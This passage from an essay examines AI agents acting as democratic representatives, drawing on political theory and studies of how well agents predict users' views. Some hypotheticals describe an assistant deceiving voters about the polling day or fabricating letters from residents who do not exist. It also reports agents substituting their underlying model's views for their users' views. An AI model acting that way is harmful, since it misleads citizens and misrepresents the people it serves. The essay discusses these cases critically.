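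A more serious difficulty is that the newcomers can't remove Carl's assistant if it treats them unfairly, as voters can remove a politician. Mansbridge describes an alternative to relying on punishment, in which people select a representative who already has suitable aims, then hold that person to account by asking for reasons and questioning them. An assistant could answer such questions from the newcomers as well as from Carl, but this would be useful only if its explanations were accurate. Selecting it well would also require knowing beforehand how it behaves. Outside organisations could audit it for people who have no power over it. The 2018 symposium included a similar suggestion for undocumented Latinos in the United States, whose interests depend partly on non-governmental organisations holding elected representatives to account.

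Salkin's theory fits the case better in one respect, because her informal representatives needn't hold office or win elections. She says they should consult the group, be transparent, welcome criticism and tolerate dissent. She also limits when an audience may treat someone as a group's spokesperson. The audience must have good reason to think the person knows enough, is willing, and has the group's authorisation, and it must overcome any presumption against treating them as a spokesperson. A council that asked a chatbot what recent arrivals think would almost certainly fail this test, because the arrivals never authorised the chatbot. Ana did authorise her agent, so these demands add less in her case.

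### What a perfect proxy would leave out

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) holds that an agent can extend a citizen's participation only if it represents their preferences accurately enough. It then considers the same problem for political parties, whose views an agent would have to reconstruct from members and records. Accuracy may be necessary, but even a perfectly accurate agent would arguably leave out part of democracy.

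Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, a later version of *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, set out six democratic values. Three are valuable in themselves:

- **Equality:** every citizen has a right to contribute equally to the procedure that ultimately controls political power.
- **Authorisation:** this control gives officials their authority and makes them accountable.
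- **Participation:** taking part in politics lets people exercise civic virtue, which some philosophers consider part of a good life.

The others are valuable for what they achieve. Conciliation gives losers reasons to accept defeat and pushes opponents towards compromise. Transformation happens when people change their preferences by engaging with one another. Collective intelligence produces better decisions by combining what different people know.

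Lazar and Manuali doubted that the models of the time could reliably predict a person's judgements, but they set that doubt aside. Even a reliable proxy can't exercise civic virtue for its owner, just as nobody else can work out at the gym for her. If participation has value in itself, Ana loses something even when her proxy votes exactly as she would have.

Lazar and Manuali's objection about changing minds is partly that many proxies extrapolate from a survey taken at the start and treat the answers as fixed. Developers could solve this by letting people update their views over several rounds. The deeper problem is that a proxy's owner doesn't meet the people she disagrees with. At a town meeting, Ana might hear a shopkeeper describe customers who can't walk far, and decide that a partial closure would be better. A very good proxy might predict this and vote accordingly. But Ana and the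 shopkeeper would never have seen the question from each other's side, and Lazar and Manuali think that experience is valuable in itself. It also helps opponents accept the result.

They also ask how proxies would affect the Condorcet jury theorem, a classic argument for collective intelligence. The theorem applies when a question has a right answer, voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 101 voters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 send equally accurate agents that run on one model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Agents that drew on their owners' knowledge would do better, so the loss depends on how much of people's diversity the agents preserve.

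For these reasons, Lazar and Manuali want language models kept out of formal decisions. They think procedures for settling conflicts should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that majority voting with protections for minorities and basic rights meets these criteria, while language models don't. They are more hopeful about using models in the informal public sphere, where people talk politics, look for information and hold leaders to account. Models could translate and simplify documents, improve what social media shows people, and help citizens discover what others think.

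The part of this argument about transparency works better against some systems than others. When a model writes a compromise for a group, the people who dislike it can't inspect how the model reached it. If proxies instead cast votes that officials count, the counting is as transparent as it was before. How each proxy chose its vote becomes opaque, but its owner could check that for herself.

The loss of participation also depends on what the proxy replaces. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that voters' unwillingness to spend time on intensive deliberation is a larger obstacle than a shortage of moderators. Ana loses something if a proxy keeps her away from a meeting she used to attend, but if she never went, she loses little and the proxy might even draw her in. Lazar and Manuali's objection is most persuasive when AI agents displace political activity that people would otherwise do themselves.

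### Democracy as a struggle over power

Some supporters of democracy give deliberation a less central place. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post by the political scientist Henry Farrell about an essay he wrote with Hahrie Han, argues that many people working on AI want democracy without the politics. They favour small groups of randomly selected citizens who exchange views politely and revise them when they hear good arguments. Farrell replies that real democracies consist of people struggling over power and resources, and that at best democracy keeps the struggle peaceful and produces some fairness and good policies, with a great deal of mess.

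One of Farrell's examples is OpenAI's call for experiments in democratic decisions about AI. Participants could discuss how a chatbot should handle disputed views, but the results weren't binding, and the call left out questions such as who decides on releases and who gets the money. Farrell uses Pitkin's account of descriptive representation to explain why this model appeals to engineers. A small group that resembles the public provides information about it, and improving the resemblance is a technical problem. But providing information about people doesn't authorize anyone to act for them or give them a way to hold the group accountable.

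This criticism applies only partly to Lazar and Manuali, who also stress conflicting interests and complain that experiments put participants in the comfortable position of a jury. It applies more strongly to anyone who makes changing minds through calm discussion a requirement for every AI system. Farrell and Han think people form their political views in lasting groups, such as parties and movements, where loyalty matters as well as argument.

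ISAIAH, a coalition of religious and community groups in Minnesota, depended on such loyalty in 2022, when the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion. Its progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members, some rural members and its Black barbershops supported the ruling. After difficult discussions, the coalition stayed together and helped pass a large package of social legislation the following year.

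An AI agent that followed each coalition member's view on abortion might have advised half of them to leave. One built to encourage impartial deliberation might have asked them to set aside the interests that brought them into politics. Neither would have taken into account what held the coalition together. An agent that follows its user's views could do better if the user had told it how much the coalition mattered, and a fixed standard could do better if it left room for partisanship and bargaining, as Dovi's fair-mindedness does. Some limits are still necessary, because organised groups can destroy democracies as well as sustain them, as when civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis to rise.

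### Thin and thick standards

The main objection to a fixed standard is that supporters of democracy disagree about what it should be. Dovi, Lazar and Manuali, and Farrell and Han would write different tests for an AI representative. If the standard expresses only one contested idea of democracy, imposing it on everyone looks like what the pluralist complained about. Letting citizens choose the standard by a democratic procedure would help, but they would first need to agree on the procedure.

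How strong the objection is depends on how much the standard requires. A thin standard might require only that an AI system respect every citizen's equal standing and exclude nobody from voting or being heard. A thick one would add goods such as participation, well-developed political skills or a fair distribution of resources.

*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) gives an example of thick requirements. One of its seven principles of democracy requires equal political capabilities, which include equal protection of rights, equal access to power and an equal distribution of politically relevant resources. Few democrats would reject equal protection of rights, but good democrats can disagree about equal resources, for example by opposing public funding of election campaigns. Dovi's standard is also thick in this respect, because fair-mindedness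 includes adding to the political resources of the worst-off citizens.

| Request to the assistant | Thin standard | Thick standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: vote as I say and don't show me the other side | Passes | Fails if the assistant must build her political judgement |
| Ben: decide for me and don't explain | Passes | Fails for the same reason |
| A shopkeeper: argue against public funding for poorer candidates | Passes | Fails if equal resources are required |
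| Carl: argue that recent arrivals should lose the vote | Depends on whether arguing for exclusion counts as excluding | Fails |
| Carl: tell recent arrivals the wrong polling day | Fails | Fails |

The thick standard is hard to defend as a rule for everyone because it fails Ana, Ben and the shopkeeper, though none of them is trying to weaken another citizen's vote or voice. The thin standard interferes much less, and most ideas of democracy share its core. Disagreement among democrats is therefore a good reason to keep a fixed standard thin, but not to do without one. The view that an agent should answer only to its user is also a contested idea of what democracy allows.

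Even a thin standard involves some contested judgements, because someone has to decide who counts as a member before the standard can protect members equally. Whether Carl's argument attacks equal standing depends partly on who the recent arrivals are. If they are citizens from the next town, Carl wants to take a right away from his equals. If they are foreign nationals, most democracies already exclude them from national elections, and his position on local elections is an ordinary political opinion.

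A thin standard can also permit too much. It could allow a town where every resident has an agent that votes, but no resident can explain a single decision or tell whether their agent is any good. Nobody is excluded, but it would be odd to say that the residents govern themselves. Dovi's proposal about autonomy suggests a modest addition. Every user would be able to get their agent's reasons and the opposing case on request, as well as having the power to inspect and correct the agent, which even a strong pluralist has to grant. Ana could still skip the opposing case and Ben could still leave the decisions to his assistant, but both would keep the means to change their minds.

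## Standards that combine both

A thin democratic standard rules out very little, so it gives no guidance on what an assistant should say to a town whose residents disagree about its main street. Three kinds of standard give more guidance by combining a fixed rule with users' own views.

| Standard | The same for everyone | Left to users |
|---|---|---|
| Equal approval | The rule for choosing an answer, and the answer itself | Their ratings of the possible answers, which the rule uses as data |
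| Inclusion | The rule for which views earn a place | The views, and often the verdict on whether an answer expresses them properly |
| Democratic minimum | A short list of requirements for every assistant | Everything else, including whether the assistant is a delegate or a trustee |

### Equal approval

Suppose Ana and a shopkeeper both ask the assistant whether closing the street is a good idea. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system should give them the same answer, the one that supporters and opponents approve of as highly and as equally as possible. They call this maximum equal approval and offer it as a definition of neutrality between the sides of an issue. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley published an earlier version in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), which described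 it as a way to put numbers on Wikipedia's policy of a neutral point of view.

For a question x and a possible answer y, let s₁(x, y) be the approval of people on one side and s₂(x, y) the approval of people on the other, both from 0 to 1. The rule has two steps:

1. Drop every answer that some other answer beats with one side and at least equals with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, where neither side can gain unless the other loses.
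2. From the frontier, choose the answer with the lowest value of an imbalance function, f(s₁, s₂). Stray and colleagues mainly use the difference, |s₁ − s₂|.

Without the first step, an answer that both sides rate 0.3 would count as perfectly neutral even if another answer scored 0.6 with both.

The imbalance function could also be the ratio of the two scores, or it could favour the answer with the highest score from its less satisfied side. If small changes of wording shift approval smoothly, and each side has some answer that it likes more than the other side does, all three versions pick the same point. They can disagree when researchers have tested only a few answers. Suppose one answer scores 0.80 with supporters and 0.60 with opponents, and another scores 0.59 and 0.61. Minimising the difference favours the second answer, which lowers supporters' score by 0.21 and raises opponents'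 by only 0.01. Maximising the less satisfied side's score favours the first. The designer's choice of f is therefore also a contested judgement about how much equality is worth.

### What a shared answer costs

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and student debt. For each issue they took ten questions ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, almost all from Reddit posts. They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. For each question, five AI models each gave their ordinary answer, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph of equal length. Each of the 7,434 US participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The dataset is called PARETO.

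| Answer | Average approval on the conservative side | Average approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On average, the two sides' approval was as even for Grok's answers as for the balanced ones, but both sides liked Grok's answers less. Grok's answers reached the Pareto frontier on 5% of issues, compared with 85% for the balanced answers. The balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of issues. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

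These averages give a rough estimate of how much approval is lost when everyone gets the same answer. If the two sides are equally large, average approval is about 0.75 when everyone gets the answer written for their own side, and about 0.69 when everyone gets the balanced answer. Each side's approval drops by 0.06, or about a quarter of a step on the five-point scale that participants used. Giving everyone the same one-sided answer would lower the average much more, to 0.61.

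The true loss in agreement is probably larger for an AI representative. No participant compared a balanced answer with a one-sided answer to the same question, and someone who saw both might prefer the one-sided answer by more than 0.06. GPT-5.4 also wrote for a side rather than a person, and an assistant that knew Ana's reasons for wanting the closure could presumably please her more. However, participants' fairness ratings were at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for answers from their own side. People who share an answer seem to agree with it somewhat less but feel treated almost as fairly.

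Balanced answers reduced approval far more on some issues. Approval fell by 26% among the conservative side on abortion, and by 14% among the liberal side on moving police funding to social services. Since each side had its own paragraph, Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Such complaints were rare, and participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they read, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones.

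People who object that an issue doesn't have two sides may mean that it has more than two, or that only one deserves a hearing. Stray and colleagues accept the first point and say that their rule extends to several groups. To the second, they reply that a view with enough supporters to cause a real controversy is no longer fringe, and that factions shut out of democratic processes are likely to attack democracy itself. But they would make exceptions, such as for imminent incitement to violence, and these would be fixed limits that high approval could not lift.

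Maximum equal approval suits an assistant that answers questions for the whole town. It suits Ana's own representative less well, because her rating counts only as part of her side's average and she can't choose a different test. It also can't determine how a proxy should vote, because a proxy has to cast a single vote and can't answer with two paragraphs. Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for AI systems built for advocacy, and want some widely trusted neutral ones to exist alongside them.

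### Which views earn a place

A rule of inclusion doesn't require the sides to like an answer equally. It requires the answer to represent their views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure this with the OvertonScore, named after the Overton window, the range of views that count as reasonable in public debate. For each question:

coverage = number of reasonable views the answer represents ÷ number of reasonable views

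To find people's views, the researchers had 1,208 US participants write down their opinions and vote on one another's statements, then grouped people who voted alike. An answer covers a group's view if its members give the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5 for representing their perspective. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

On gun control, the participants fell into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied two of them, for a coverage of 0.33, and the other seven models satisfied none. Over all 60 questions, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. All eight models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

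A second version of the measure weights each view by its number of supporters. This raises o4-mini's coverage to 0.66, because the two groups it satisfied contained 66% of the participants. The gap between the two versions can be much wider, as on gay conversion therapy, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only 2 of 13 views but 82% of the people. A designer has to decide whether to give equal weight to each view or to each person.

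The word "reasonable" also contains a fixed standard. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Their method of grouping people didn't check either condition. About 60 people answered each question, and some groups had a single member. The number of groups ranged from 3 on transgender rights to 19 on firing government workers. As Stray and colleagues object, adding another view never lowers the score, even though it makes an answer longer and may reduce other people's approval.

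Voting theory offers a way to decide who gets a place when space is limited. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, consider elections in which each voter approves as many candidates as they like. With n voters and k seats, a committee provides justified representation if, whenever at least n/k voters approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters has an approved candidate on the committee. Giving the seats to the candidates with the most approvals doesn't guarantee this, because if 51% of voters approve the same k candidates, those candidates win every seat.

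The same rule can select which positions to include in an answer. If the assistant has room for four positions about the street in an answer to a town of 100 residents, a group needs 25 members to qualify.

| Position | Residents who approve of it | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Close the street completely | 45 | Yes |
| Close it except to deliveries | 30 | Yes |
| Keep it open | 25 | Yes, just |
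| Close it at weekends | 18 | No |

The 18 residents who would accept a weekend closure are too few to be guaranteed representation on their own. But they and 12 others approve of the exception for deliveries, and together these 30 residents are a large enough group to have that guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the length of the answer. If the assistant had room for only three positions, a group would need 34 members, and only the supporters of complete closure would qualify.

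The guarantee is fairly weak because, as *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) points out, a group counts as represented once a single member is. In the example, the assistant could describe the weekend closure instead of the exception for deliveries, and 12 of the 30 would find nothing they approve of. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) studies stricter rules, including one under which the winners must represent groups of equal size. However, Aziz and colleagues showed that for certain sets of votes, no committee can satisfy some stricter rules.

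In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues applied a version of justified representation to 100 US residents' opinions on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. They used a language model to condense the opinions into five statements, then surveyed 100 new people and matched each statement with 20 of them. Of the new people, 93 said their statement captured their opinion mostly or perfectly. Using new people makes this a fairly demanding test, but it measured how well each person's matched statement fitted them, not what they thought of the five as a set.

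Votes need a different kind of inclusion, because a single vote has only one result. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters suggests dividing influence across a series of decisions. If 60% of the people who train a chatbot dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, a majority vote on each answer would exclude emojis every time. A proportional rule would include them in about 40% of answers. Under one such rule, if 30% of voters can agree on an acceptable option in every round, they will be satisfied with at least 30% of the decisions. A town could let every proxy follow its own user completely and still protect minorities through the rule that combines the votes. Ana still might not get the main street closed, but she wouldn't lose every vote just because she is in a minority.

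Without a fixed rule, AI systems tend to lose some of this breadth. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models that summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs represented minority views less well, probably because few of the opinions expressed them. But an assistant can cover many views in some tasks and follow its user in others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes covering a range of views from being faithful to one chosen perspective, and says a single system may pursue both. Ana's assistant could write her a one-sided speech and still give her the full range of opinion when she asks what the town thinks.

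### Whether approval can support a standard

Both maximum equal approval and the OvertonScore depend on how people rate answers, and people can like a poor or false answer. Stray and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons participants gave for liking an answer. Of the comments on well-liked balanced answers, 88% praised a respectful tone and 72% praised clarity, while 13% mentioned factual accuracy and 3% mentioned evidence. Participants may have cared about accuracy without mentioning it, but the study didn't test whether they could detect errors. Their ratings of approval, fairness and the quality of the summary also tended to rise and fall together. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence of a single stable attitude, but it could also mean that people who like an answer rate it highly on everything.

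Stray and colleagues mainly reply that the two sides check each other. If an answer misleads readers in favour of the closure, opponents should notice and approve of it less. They cite research in which a similarly partisan process worked well for fact-checking by the public. They also argue that most real controversies involve values as well as facts, including different views about which sources to trust, and they limited their study to such questions. They expect their rule to push AI systems towards the truth, but leave testing this to future experiments.

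The reply is persuasive for falsehoods that help one side, but it fails for those that suit both. Suppose the assistant falsely blames the congestion on recent arrivals. Supporters of the closure might like the answer because it admits there is too much traffic, and opponents might like it because it doesn't blame their cars. Neither side has a reason to object. The recent arrivals do, but they aren't one of the two sides.

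The ratings can hide this problem, depending on how the designer groups people. Suppose the town has 80 long-standing residents and 20 recent arrivals, and each group splits evenly over closing the street. The long-standing residents rate the answer 0.8 and the recent arrivals rate it 0.3. Supporters and opponents of the closure then both give it an average of 0.7, so the answer looks balanced. Comparing long-standing residents with recent arrivals would reveal a difference of 0.5.

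Stray and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to decide which sides deserve to be included. They defined sides separately for each issue, because many participants held liberal views on some issues and conservative views on others. For future work, they suggest finding the sides with a method related to justified representation, so that any group with similar views gets a place if it is large enough. In the example, the 20 recent arrivals would be a large enough group if the designer allowed at least five sides. But someone still has to choose the number of sides and decide whose opinions to collect. If the town surveyed only registered voters and the arrivals hadn't registered, they would be left out however many sides the designer allowed.

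A related objection is that treating unequal groups equally preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small side as much weight as a large one, which helps many groups that have little power. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other away from the shared source, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be right. However, their rule helps a small group in this way only if the designer has recognised it as a side.

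### A democratic minimum

A democratic minimum can prohibit this kind of harm directly, whether or not it lowers someone's rating. The minimum applies to every user's assistant, and the user's own views are the standard for everything beyond it. Based on the earlier arguments, it might prohibit assistants from deceiving people about how to vote, or stopping them from voting or being heard. It might also require that users be able to inspect their assistant's conduct, correct it and dismiss it, and get its reasons and the opposing case on request.

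An assistant must meet these requirements first, rather than have them just count towards an overall score. Suppose a designer gives Carl's satisfaction a weight of 80% and democratic conduct a weight of 20%. An assistant that pleases Carl by telling recent arrivals the wrong polling day scores 1 for satisfaction and 0 for conduct, a total of 0.80. An honest assistant that scores 0.7 for satisfaction and 1 for conduct totals only 0.76. Under a democratic minimum, the dishonest assistant fails regardless of its satisfaction score.

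Much of what Carl wants meets the minimum. If he asks for a leaflet against giving recent arrivals parking permits, nobody loses a vote or a say, so the leaflet is good if it makes his case the way he wants. It is less clear whether his argument for taking away their vote meets the minimum, because the minimum could apply to an assistant's conduct or to its user's aims. If it applies to aims, the assistant must refuse to help. If it applies to conduct, the assistant may write Carl an honest speech, but may not invent crimes by recent arrivals or flood the council with letters from residents who don't exist.

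Stray and colleagues' warning about excluded factions gives some support to the version that applies to conduct, but they have in mind an answer that presents an unpopular view next to the opposing one, and Carl's speech would stand alone. A stronger reason for this version is that the town can apply it without first deciding whether the recent arrivals are Carl's political equals, since everyone can agree that letters from invented residents are fraudulent. The drawback is that Carl might win honestly, with the help of an assistant that respected the minimum throughout. A town that wants to prevent that result would do better to protect the right to vote in law than to rely on every assistant to refuse.

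### Compromise or thin substantive position

This arrangement leads to different verdicts than a thin standard alone would. It still looks like the substantive position with a thin standard, because Carl can't waive the minimum.

| What the assistant does | User's view alone | Thin standard alone | Minimum plus user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes Ana a speech for a partial closure when she asked for a complete one | Fails | Passes | Fails |
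| Tells recent arrivals the wrong polling day, as Carl asked | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A combined standard requires an assistant to meet a democratic minimum and also satisfy the user's own view of good representation, so it is stricter than either requirement alone. Pluralists have to accept that the user's view is not the whole test, and supporters of a democratic standard have to accept that it sets only the minimum.

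How much the pluralist concedes depends on why the assistant that lies for Carl fails. If, as Rehfeld's view implies, the only fault is the wrong done to other people, the assistant may still represent Carl well. The minimum is then an outside limit on representation, which the pluralist can accept without changing their account of a good representative. If the lie instead makes the assistant a bad representative of Carl, then good representation depends partly on something he doesn't control, which is the substantive position.

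The two explanations lead to the same conclusion about Carl but differ over what a town could later add to the minimum. If the minimum exists to protect other people, the town can't easily add a rule that Ana must read the opposing case before she votes, because skipping it does her neighbours little harm. If the minimum describes good representation, a council that believes citizens need political judgement has a reason to add that rule, and perhaps others. Basing the minimum on protecting other people is therefore safer for anyone who wants to keep it small. The user's power to inspect and correct the assistant fits this justification less well, since it mainly protects Ana from her own assistant, but even a strong pluralist already accepts that power.

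## Whether a user's views are clear enough to serve as the standard

Under the combined standard, Ana's assistant is judged by her views once it meets the democratic minimum. This works only if she has views on the questions the assistant faces, the assistant can learn those views, and they are the right ones to use.

### Whether people have settled views

One way to check whether people have settled views is to ask them the same question twice. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed a survey in which about 2,000 Americans answered some questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. They measured how far each answer was from the average answer to that question. If average support for closing the street is 55 out of 100 and Ana's is 85, her deviation is 30. About 61% of the variation in these deviations was stable, and the other 39% was noise. Answers to ten questions about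 support for policies were about as stable as the rest.

Most people therefore have views of their own, but even a perfect record of Ana's answers in March would not match some of her answers in April. The noise probably includes misread questions and careless clicks as well as real uncertainty, so it doesn't mean that 39% of people's opinions are imaginary.

People's views are likely to be less settled on unfamiliar topics. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents to represent them on household energy, a subject on which few people have firm opinions. When asked whether they supported various proposals, the participants sometimes chose "neither", but their agents never did. One participant was evenly split over a proposal and complained that the agent had come out in favour. When a user has no opinion, the user's views can't show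 whether the agent chose correctly.

The user may still have a view about what the agent should do in that case. Ben might want it to abstain, ask him, or decide for him. But views about representation change too. All of Fell's participants at first preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with permission, and some expected to allow it more independence as they came to trust it. A user-relative standard therefore has to specify when to record the user's views and how often to update that record.

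### How well agents learn them

In Andrew Hall's class at Stanford, 30 students voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that the votes would later serve as a test. Each student then spent a class session teaching an agent how they would vote. According to Free Systems, the agents matched the students' votes 62% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Two agents matched all ten votes.

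The two students with perfect scores had both asked their agents to challenge them. One asked for ten controversial questions that the agent expected her to find hard, and the other told his agent to argue with his answers. Hall's team calculated that two perfect scores would occur about once in 4,600 tries if the agents flipped coins. It is fairer to assume that every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, in which case at least two of 30 agents would get perfect scores about 3% of the time. The students' methods may well have helped, but the two scores are weak evidence that they did.

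The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so the class's results probably understate what AI can do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to predict how 267 people would choose between pairs of lotteries. The model was right 74% of the time given 13 of a person's past choices, and 71% given the person's written instructions. GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

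Predictions about politics have been more accurate still. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predicted Americans' presidential votes with about 85% accuracy. In tests for *Agora* (2026), a tool for practising consensus-finding, a model used interviews to predict people's positions on two employment policies with 82% accuracy. The tasks differ, so these scores don't show how much of the improvement over Hall's class came from stronger models. It is fairly easy to guess from a voter's ideology whether they chose Biden or Trump, but harder to guess their view of a shareholder proposal.

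Representing someone also takes more than knowing how they would vote. A week later, Hall put the students' agents in a simulated legislature, where they could trade votes for tokens. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and used the tokens on the others. The student thought he would have wanted that. Another agent changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. That student suspected she had told the agent what she believed but hadn't given it enough to defend her position under pressure.

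### Learning about the person or the average

An agent can match most users' answers without learning anything about them. If 70 of 100 residents support closing the street, an agent that votes yes for everybody is right for 70% of them. That agent scores higher than Hall's agents did, but it misrepresents all 30 opponents.

Ahn and colleagues compared AI predictions with this kind of shortcut, which predicted that each person would give the average of other people's answers to each question. The average was more accurate than the AI models in all four datasets they examined. In one, the AI was 89.0% as accurate as people repeating their own earlier answers, while the average was 92.6% as accurate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where many models with low average errors stayed close to typical scores.

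High accuracy figures for AI agents that imitate people should be read with caution. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes agents built from interviews and surveys that matched people's answers 86% as well as the people matched their own when asked again. But *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives a figure of 74% for agents that knew only people's demographics, so the rest of what the agents knew about each person added only 12 percentage points.

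In the survey that people took twice, the AI recovered about a tenth of the stable differences that were specific to a person and a question. It recovered about a quarter on policies but less than 1% on other topics. More detailed descriptions of people helped somewhat. In another dataset, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1, although current models might do better.

A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of these differences. So an assistant would probably learn more by asking Ana about the street than by studying her answers to hundreds of other questions. This limits the usefulness of a voting proxy, whose main attraction is that it can handle questions its owner has never been asked.

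Errors can also add up when agents represent many people. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 vote Democratic, and an AI predicts 85 of the votes correctly. If all 15 errors count Republican votes as Democratic, the predicted Democratic share rises from 60% to 75%. If the errors are balanced, the share hardly changes. Qi and colleagues found that some groups' predicted vote shares were off by 10 points or more despite high accuracy for individuals.

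Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer didn't fix this, because a majority vote doesn't remove a mistake the model makes every time. Telling the model to be fair could double the error for a group. Changing the information in the voter profiles had mixed effects. Removing education reduced Claude's largest error for an education group by 64%, but removing race increased the average error for racial groups by more than 40%.

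### When the model's own views replace the user's

If an agent knows too little about its user, it has to guess the rest, and its underlying model may already lean towards an answer. *Habermolt* looks for signs of this in opinions that agents wrote on its deliberation platform. Some agents wrote from their stored memory of the user, while others first interviewed the user about the topic. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical texts.

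| How the agent produced the opinion | Number of opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt's own system | 766 | 0.745 |
| From an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 107 | 0.747 |
| After a fresh interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Opinions based on longer user profiles were, if anything, slightly more alike (the correlation between profile length and similarity to other opinions was +0.15).

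These results suggest that the model's own views are influencing the agents' opinions. If the agents were drawing mainly on what they know about their users, different users' agents should express different opinions. A quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the similarity, because the agents that users ran elsewhere had equally similar opinions and presumably used a wider range of models. Language models may tend to respond to these topics in similar ways.

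But the evidence doesn't prove this. Only 33 opinions followed a fresh interview, and those users had chosen to take part in the discussion, so they may have had stronger or more unusual views. Texts can also be similar in style but express different positions, and an interview might add personal details without making the opinion more faithful to the user's views. Most importantly, the comparison doesn't include what the users would have written themselves. A better test would be to collect users' own opinions first, then ask the model for its opinion without giving it a user profile. If an agent's text was closer to the model's opinion than to its user's, the case for leakage would be much stronger.

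Fell compared agents' answers with people's own, and some of the agents' errors went in one direction. One proposal would slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its user disagreed about it, the agent was the one in favour. Users worried about needing their cars urgently, while the agents, which had no information about users' driving, focused on benefits to the electricity grid. Leakage would produce this pattern, but 12 people and one model are too few to show how common it is.

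### What users think of their agents

One might expect users to notice when an agent misrepresents them. The largest test of what users think is the AI safety budget study by Anthis and colleagues. On deepfakes, for example, participants could fund detection tools, public education, penalties or the removal of content. They went through three procedures in random order: joining the discussion directly, sending an agent and giving input to a single AI. On a scale out of 10, their average rating was highest for joining directly, lower for sending an agent and lowest for giving input to a single AI.

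Anthis and colleagues report that, on a longer questionnaire, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using a single AI and taking part directly. On the ten-point ratings, the agents closed a little over half of that gap. For fairness, they closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

Participants generally thought their agents represented them accurately and said only things they would have said themselves. Yet these judgements explained almost none of their preference for taking part directly. Some participants disliked having no control once the discussion began, and one felt that other agents had "steamrolled" theirs. An agent can therefore express its user's policy views accurately without giving the user everything they want from representation, which may include speaking for themselves.

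The participants' trust had limits, and 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate the process. Ratings of trust and accuracy also depend on users' own judgement, which other research suggests can be poor.

In Fell's study, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell gave the agents and their users new questions, agreement between each agent and its user on which side to take ranged from almost none to complete. Fell thinks helping to build an agent encourages people to trust it too much. Participants corrected bad answers during the interview, so most had seen good ones by the end. They may also have felt some pride in what they had helped make, or mistaken general statements for insights about themselves.

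Some users also moved towards their agents' views. One participant wanted a discount energy tariff for poorer households to depend on when they used power, partly so that people wouldn't watch television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change their habits. The participant then said the agent had captured everything they would want, even though it had said something different from what they had. An agent can therefore match its user because the user's views have changed, and someone who checks only afterwards can't distinguish this from accurate representation.

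Ellis and Huang found a similar problem when money was at stake. Each person chose whether an agent using their past choices or one using their written instructions should make decisions that could affect their bonus. Their choices were not significantly better than guesses. A fair test should therefore compare an agent with views the user recorded before meeting it, as Hall's class did, instead of relying on the user's verdict.

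### Which of Ben's views should count

Even a user's present preferences can conflict. When people's written instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions. Unless the user has said which should take priority, the company that trained the model has partly decided which one the model follows.

Ben's case is harder because he wants an assistant with better judgement than his own. Suppose he supports closing the main street because he thinks it will shorten his drive to work, but the traffic report predicts it will add ten minutes. The assistant could use three standards.

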